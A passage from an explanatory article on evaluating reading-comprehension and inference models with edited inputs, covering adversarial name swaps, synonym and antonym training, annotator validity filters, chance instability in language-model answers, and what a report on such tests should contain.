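| Ordinary | 54.7 | 51.7 | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
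| Data augmentation | 18.9 | 20.7 | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| Adversarial training | 28.3 | 23.8 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Training on random swaps protected the model better than training on swaps found by search, which Welbl and colleagues think may have led the model to overfit. The defence worked nearly as well with new names, so it did not depend on memorising particular ones.

The overall score does not show that data augmentation lowered F1 on answerable questions by 4.9 points while raising it on unanswerable ones by 4.7, so the model had become more likely to abstain. This change alone is too small to explain the 36-point fall in the attack's success rate. On NewsQA, the same defence cut the success rate from 37.3% to 20.8% without lowering the score on answerable questions.

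Much of the improvement could come from a simpler rule, a form of word matching in which the model abstains whenever a name in the question is missing from the passage. This rule could defeat many attacks, because the replacement names came from thousands of candidates and most would not occur in the passage. Testing with new names does not rule this out, because most of them would be missing too. A harder test would swap in a name that the passage does mention, such as "Panthers" for "Broncos" in the question about practice facilities.

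Two further results suggest that the model learned more than this rule. The augmented BERT's F1 also rose on AddSent, from 66.0 to 70.3 (the paper's text gives the gain as 3.7 points), and on AddOneSent, from 74.9 to 76.5. AddSent does not change the question, so the names in the question usually still appear in the passage, and checking for missing names would not help the model choose between the true sentence and the distractor.

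The other result comes from training data with a built-in answer-type shortcut. Welbl and colleagues trained models on SQuAD questions whose passages contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single date for a "when" question, then tested them on passages with several candidates. As a control, they trained and tested models on a random mixture of both kinds of passage. The table gives F1 scores for the smaller version of BERT.

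| Type of answer | Shortcut in training | With edited questions added | Control without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

When a passage contains one date but the edited question has no answer, a model that always returns the date gets it wrong. Including these questions in training therefore trains the model to use the rest of the question. This training closed about a quarter to a third of the gap to the control, though the control's test questions were somewhat different. The model still had not been trained to choose between several dates, which may explain the rest of the gap.

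### Synonym training and antonym failures

Training on label-preserving edits can make a model worse at noticing changes in meaning. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen and colleagues measured this on textual inference with two attacks. One replaced words with synonyms and succeeded if the model changed its prediction. The other replaced one word with its antonym and succeeded if the model kept its prediction.

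The experiment compared ordinary training with three alternatives. SAFER randomly replaces words with synonyms throughout training. A2T is a more traditional form of adversarial training against synonym attacks. Balanced adversarial training uses both synonyms and antonyms. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
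|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| SAFER | 10.6 | 63.3 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| A2T | 21.7 | 56.5 | 19.8 | 56.8 |
| Balanced | 25.7 | 34.3 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

SAFER greatly reduced synonym failures but increased antonym failures by about 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed, so the usual test would not have revealed the increase in antonym failures.

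Balanced training reduces both failures by changing how the model represents sentences internally. Let *x* be the original, *s* a version with synonyms, *a* a version with an antonym, and *d* the distance between two representations. The more successful of two versions adds this term to the ordinary training objective:

max(0, *d*(*x*, *s*) + *m* − *d*(*x*, *a*))

Suppose the margin *m* is 1, *d*(*x*, *s*) is 0.1 and *d*(*x*, *a*) is 0.2. The term is then 0.9. If the antonym version moves away until *d*(*x*, *a*) is 0.8, the term falls to 0.3. Training therefore pulls synonyms toward the original and pushes antonyms away, which corrects the misaligned distance that Tramèr and colleagues identified, at least for these edits.

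The scores are limited evidence of understanding. The added term doesn't specify the new label, and the antonym attack counts only unchanged predictions as failures, so a model that switches to another wrong label passes. Some antonyms also leave the correct label unchanged, and in those cases the model is right to keep its prediction. Because training and testing used the same kinds of swap, the results cannot show whether balanced training would help against other edits, such as a change of tense.

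### Why one defence helped on both tests

SAFER improved one kind of robustness but weakened the other, while Welbl and colleagues' defence reduced overstability and also helped on AddSent, a label-preserving test. These results are compatible because AddSent and synonym swaps require different things of a model. To resist an AddSent distractor, a model must detect that a sentence about NBC does not answer a question about ABC. It must detect much the same kind of mismatch to abstain on a question with a swapped name. Both tests require the model to distinguish between different names, so training on one can help with the other. A synonym swap instead requires the model to treat different words as equivalent, and doing this too much can make it miss real differences.

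The source of SAFER's synonyms may have made the problem worse. Chen and colleagues took them from a word's close neighbours in GloVe, the same word vectors that AddSent uses to find names and numbers that change a question's meaning. Words with opposite meanings also often have similar vectors, so some of the "synonyms" may have changed the meaning. If so, SAFER trained the model to ignore changes that mattered. Better synonyms might weaken the trade-off, though they did not test this.

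Their other results also suggest the trade-off is not inevitable. A2T reduced BERT's synonym failures without increasing its antonym failures. On a second task, judging whether two questions are duplicates, A2T lowered BERT's synonym failures from 21.2% to 14.7% and its antonym failures from 44.9% to 36.3%, but RoBERTa's antonym failures rose slightly. SAFER had no significant effect on negation failures in textual inference, but it increased them on duplicate questions. The trade-off seems to depend on how strongly the training favours unchanged predictions and which edits it treats as harmless.

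Training on label-changing edits has the opposite risk. After data augmentation, BERT scored lower on answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions, which suggests that it had started to abstain on questions it should have answered. Adding label-preserving rewordings to the same training set might have prevented this. Rauter and colleagues got a better balance on handwritten digits by training on both kinds of image.

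There is less evidence on whether this trade-off affects current language models. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited programming tasks, had six leading models of the time write code for them, and ran that code against the original tests. The code still passed in 85% of cases after 90% of the task text was removed. They conclude that models often ignore changes in meaning as if they were harmless noise, and they call for training that rewards models both for staying steady and for adapting. But they did not vary the models' training, so the study can't show whether training against noise caused the problem. The models may also have recognised well-known programming tasks from the few words that remained.

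## What a drop in score does and does not measure

Most of the results so far compare a model's scores before and after an edit. A shortcut is only one possible cause of a drop. The gold answer may be wrong for the edited text, or the text may have become harder for any reader. Language models also sometimes give different answers to the same question by chance.

### How many automatic edits are valid?

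Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, checked automatic attacks on five language tasks. In one task, made from SQuAD, a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The attacks misspell words, swap in synonyms or rearrange sentences, and are meant to preserve the correct label. They found that around 90% of the attacks changed the meaning or misled human annotators too.

The breakdown of that figure doesn't support this description, because most of the discarded examples never reached an annotator. A successful attack had to pass four filters:

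1. It also fooled two other models.
2. It changed no more than 15% of the words.
3. At least four of five annotators chose the same label.
4. The annotators' majority label was the original one.

The first two filters are automatic, and an attack that fools only one model may still be valid. The appendix to *Adversarial GLUE* gives the percentage of successful word-level attacks that each filter removed. The last column, calculated from the others, is the percentage of examples shown to annotators that failed the third or fourth filter.

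| Task | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 | Rejected by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 53 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 71 |
| Inference (RTE) | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 58 |
| Question and sentence | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 70 |
| Duplicate questions | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 68 |

So annotators rejected between half and three quarters of what they saw. This may overstate how many edits were invalid. Any competent model will change its answer if an edit changes the correct label, so the first filter is more likely to pass invalid edits than valid ones. The third filter, which requires four correct votes out of five, is also strict. Annotators were right 80.4% of the time on average on unedited MNLI examples, so if their mistakes were independent, about 25% of those examples would fail it. Wang and colleagues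 did not put unedited examples through the same filters, which would have shown how many rejections the edits caused.

Annotators rejected 22% to 54% of the misspellings they saw, depending on the task, but 57% to 78% of the synonym swaps from TextFooler, a widely used attack.

Some invalid edits seem to have passed all four filters. In one published example, the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. One question is whether a person can learn MMA at 24. The attack changes the other from "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" to "You can learn MMA at 24?", so the two now match. The gold label is still "not equivalent", so a model that correctly answers "equivalent" is marked wrong.

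### How wrong labels change the failure rate

Suppose a share *e* of the edits are invalid. Let *r* be the model's failure rate on valid edits and *k* the share of invalid edits on which it loses the point. The measured failure rate is

*m* = (1 − *e*)*r* + *ek*

For a perfect reader, *r* is 0 and *k* is 1, so the measured failure rate equals the share of invalid edits. Other models may gain from the same errors, and which ones gain depends on the kind of edit:

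- An invalid label-preserving edit has in fact changed the correct answer. A careful reader changes its answer and seems oversensitive, while a model that ignores the change gets the point.
- An invalid label-changing edit has left the old answer correct. A careful reader keeps it and seems overstable. If the designer only checks whether the answer changed, a model that switches to a wrong answer gets the point.

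A small share of invalid edits can make up a large share of the recorded failures. For example, a test might have 1,000 edits, of which 50 are invalid. A model that fails on 10% of the valid edits and is marked wrong on 45 of the invalid ones has 95 real failures and 45 false ones, so 32% of its recorded failures are false. A better model that fails on only 2% of the valid edits has 19 real failures and perhaps the same 45 false ones, so 70% are false. Its measured failure rate is 6.4%, more than three times the true rate. A test that was accurate enough for the models of 2017 may therefore be too inaccurate for those of 2026.

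If people have checked a sample of the recorded failures, a designer can make a rough correction, as in the estimate of about 46% for Welbl and colleagues' name swaps (54.7% × 0.84). This estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The 100 checked attacks represent the rest. With a sample of this size, the true share of valid attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 90%, which would put the corrected rate between 41% and 49%.
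- The researchers judged validity correctly.
- If the first success on a question was invalid, no valid one existed. But Welbl and colleagues observed that vulnerable questions often had several successful attacks. If every such question had a valid one, the rate would still be 54.7%.

The corrected figure of about 46% also includes questions that BERT had answered wrongly before the edit. Only 56.4% of its original answers to the vulnerable questions matched a gold answer exactly. If valid attacks were equally common whether or not the original answer was right, BERT kept an exactly correct answer after a valid attack on about 26% of questions (0.46 × 0.564). Unlike the 54.7% from the same experiment, this 26% fits the definition of overstability that requires a correct answer before the edit.

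### Changes that cancel out

Suppose an edit turns 10 of a model's 100 answers from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. The score falls by only 2 points, although 18 answers switched. It would fall by the same amount if 2 answers turned wrong and nothing else changed. Consistency and DICE, the measure Schlegel and colleagues used for football reports, avoid this problem because they compare answers example by example.

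If a model's answers vary by chance, a count of changes can include some that the edit didn't cause. When a model has a probability *s* of answering a question correctly, two independent attempts differ in correctness with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). If *s* is 0.9 for each of 100 questions, about 18 answers will change between correct and incorrect across two runs on identical text. A designer needs to know how many answers change without an edit before attributing any changes to the edit.

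Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, made this comparison for eight language models. They took up to 500 questions from each of four general benchmarks and put about 10,000 tokens of random three- to eight-letter strings before each question. Each model answered every question 20 times without the added text and twice with each of ten different texts.

For question *i*, let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy with the added text minus its accuracy without it. The ordinary change in score is the average of Δᵢ. Zhang and colleagues also report two other measures:

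- Instability is the average of |Δᵢ|, so gains and losses cannot cancel out.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average loss on the 10% of questions that the added text harmed most.

Chance alone makes both measures positive. To estimate this effect, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew two groups of answers from the runs without added text, treated one group as if it had the text, and calculated the same measures. They then subtracted these estimates from the observed values. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the observed instability was 6.5 points, of which chance accounted for 2.2. The table gives corrected results for six of the models on that benchmark. The first column is in percent, and the others are in percentage points.

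| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Loss on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1 kept the same average score but lost nearly 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Across all four benchmarks, instability reached 13.6 points and the loss on the worst-affected tenth reached 53.2.

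These changes are hard to explain by a shortcut, because random letters contain no rival answer and almost no words to match. The affected questions also differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' values of Δᵢ was 0.00, whereas a shared shortcut would tend to make models fail on the same questions, as BERT and RoBERTa often did under Welbl and colleagues' attack. Chance does not explain the changes either, because the pattern was repeatable within a single model, with an average correlation of 0.73 between random halves of its answers. Some of the changed answers in any test with added text may therefore come from an instability unrelated to how the model reads.

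The benchmarks in this study have no passages, so the size of the effect may differ in reading comprehension. The models also answered with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its loss on the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4.

Editing a passage can help a reading-comprehension model as well as harm it. Wu and colleagues found 85 questions that at least two encoder models got wrong with the original Wikipedia passage and right with the later version. Even edits that vandalized the passage sometimes led to a correct answer.

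### What each control rules out

An edit can make a question harder or its wording less familiar. No single control separates these effects from reliance on a shortcut, but each control narrows the possible causes of a drop in score.

| Control | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the original version of each question | The edited questions were harder to begin with | The edit made them harder |
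| Repeated runs on the original version | Chance variation in the answers | Any real effect of the edit |
| An irrelevant edit of the same size | Length, or sensitivity to any change | Difficulty or odd wording specific to the real edit |
| Human scores on both versions | Wrong gold answers and text that is hard for everyone | Text that is unfamiliar only to models |
| Content of the wrong answers | General confusion | Which of several rules led to that answer |

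Suppose a model's score falls from 85% to 60% when a designer adds a distractor, and from 85% to 81% when the added sentence is unrelated but equally long. About 21 of the 25 points then depend on the distractor's content, if the effects of length and content add up. If people score 92% without the distractor and 90% with it, the edited questions are still clear to human readers. Comparing the model with people is fair only if both are scored the same way.

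The wrong answers can show whether the distractor attracted the model, but they need their own baseline, because a model that is guessing will sometimes pick the distractor's answer by chance. If a passage names four people, including the right answer and the distractor's, a model that picks a wrong name at random will choose the distractor's a third of the time. In Jia and Liang's experiment, 96.6% of the models' new wrong answers came from the added sentence, far more than guessing would produce in a passage of several sentences.

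### Why two drops are often not comparable

A drop on edits chosen because they lower scores is not comparable with a drop on ordinary edits. On Wu and colleagues' Wikipedia revisions, for example, the encoder model DeBERTa-large lost 0.5% of its F1 on the full set of edited SQuAD passages and 15% on the challenge set of selected edits.

Selecting questions that the model got wrong only after the edit can create a drop in score even when the edit has no effect. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and it runs once on the originals and once on harmless edits. About nine answers will change from right to wrong by chance. A challenge set made of those nine questions would show a fall from 100% to 0% if it were scored on the same answers, but in a new run the model would again have a 90% chance of answering each version correctly.

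One remedy is to select the questions with one set of answers and measure the drop with another. Zhang and colleagues did this to check their main method. GPT-5.4's score on the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro dropped 36.8 points when they used the same answers for both steps and 29.0 points when they used separate sets.

Using one model to select attacks can also distort a comparison between models. Wang and colleagues kept only attacks that fooled versions of BERT and RoBERTa. A newly trained BERT then scored 33.7 on the resulting benchmark, compared with 85.8 on the ordinary tasks, and on some tasks it did worse than random guessing. ELECTRA, which was not used to select the attacks, still fell from 93.2 to 41.7, so the attacks exposed weaknesses that the models share. But neither drop measures how often a typical misspelling or synonym would mislead these models.

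Drops in score are also hard to compare across datasets. A fall from 80% to 70% and one from 20% to 10% are both 10 points, but the first removes an eighth of the correct answers and the second removes half. A model that starts near zero can hardly fall. GPT-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0 point on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, but it answered only 3.8% of them correctly without the added text. Datasets also differ in how many edits are invalid and how many leave the evidence untouched. So a larger drop on DROP than on SQuAD does not by itself show that a model uses more shortcuts on DROP.

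### Why passing a test does not establish reading

A model that understands a passage well enough to answer any question about it will pass every valid test on that passage, so failing one refutes the claim that it understands the passage that well. Passing does not prove the claim, even if the test has every control in place, because the model might have used a rule that the test was not designed to detect.

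In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) made this argument about a related method. Researchers often check a textual-inference dataset for shortcuts by training a model on only the second sentence of each pair. If the model does well, the dataset contains a shortcut. Some researchers had also concluded that a dataset is sound if such a model fails.

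To show that this doesn't follow, Feng and colleagues planted an obvious shortcut that no such model could find. They added one code word to each sentence, and the two words together give the label:

| Code word in first sentence | With B in second | With D in second | With F in second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

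Each code word occurs with all three labels, so the code word in one sentence doesn't help a model predict the label. But a model given both sentences can get every answer right using the code words, without understanding either sentence.

They then looked for shortcuts of this kind in SNLI, a real dataset. A BERT model that saw only the second sentence got 70.1% right. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, which means the model solved about 15% of the examples that had seemed to require both sentences. In one of them, the second sentence is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", a label the noun alone gives a human reader no reason to choose. It probably did so because people in the training examples smile at cameras.

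The same reasoning applies to edits. A fifth program for the question about the Oslo clinic searches for a sentence that contains every name and number in the question and returns the person named there, or abstains if there is no such sentence. This program passes all five edits from the earlier example, both label-preserving and label-changing. It ignores the distractors because they do not mention Oslo, abstains when the question asks about Bergen, and returns Ida Voss when her name replaces Mara Lind's. But if the question is "Who closed the Oslo clinic in 1921?", it still answers "Mara Lind", because it does not check the verb.

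A designer could add an edit that changes the verb, but a slightly better program would pass that test and still fail on an edit involving "almost". Feng and colleagues argue that nobody can list every such test in advance, because anyone who could would already have a set of rules that solves the task.

A model that passes many different tests deserves more trust than one that passes none, although no finite set of tests proves anything about a model or a person. How much more trust it deserves depends on which rules the tests would have exposed. Passing the five edits is good evidence that a model is not the word matcher or the memory reader. It is no evidence against the program that checks names and numbers, and adding a hundred more name swaps would not help, because that program would pass them too.

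A failure counts against a model only if the edit is valid, the instructions are clear and the scoring is fair. Even then, it does not show that the model never uses the full passage. People also make mistakes on these tests, and a model may use a shortcut on one question and the full passage on the next.

### What a report on an edit test should contain

For either kind of edit, readers need at least the following information to interpret a drop:

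- How the designer made and selected the edits, whether any model took part in the selection, and how many versions of each question the model answered. If there was more than one, the report should say whether the score is the average or the worst.
- How many edits people checked, what they counted as valid, and the share of valid edits both in a random sample and among the recorded failures.
- For the same questions before and after the edit, how many answers stayed right, turned wrong, turned right and stayed wrong, with the same counts for two runs on unedited text.
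- Human scores on both versions, with the same scoring as for the model.
- The result of a control edit of similar size that should not trigger the suspected shortcut.
- For label-preserving edits, how many of the new wrong answers are the one that the shortcut predicts, such as the name in a distractor, and how many would be expected by chance.
- For label-changing edits, whether the model could abstain, and how often it kept its old answer, gave the new gold answer or gave some other wrong answer.
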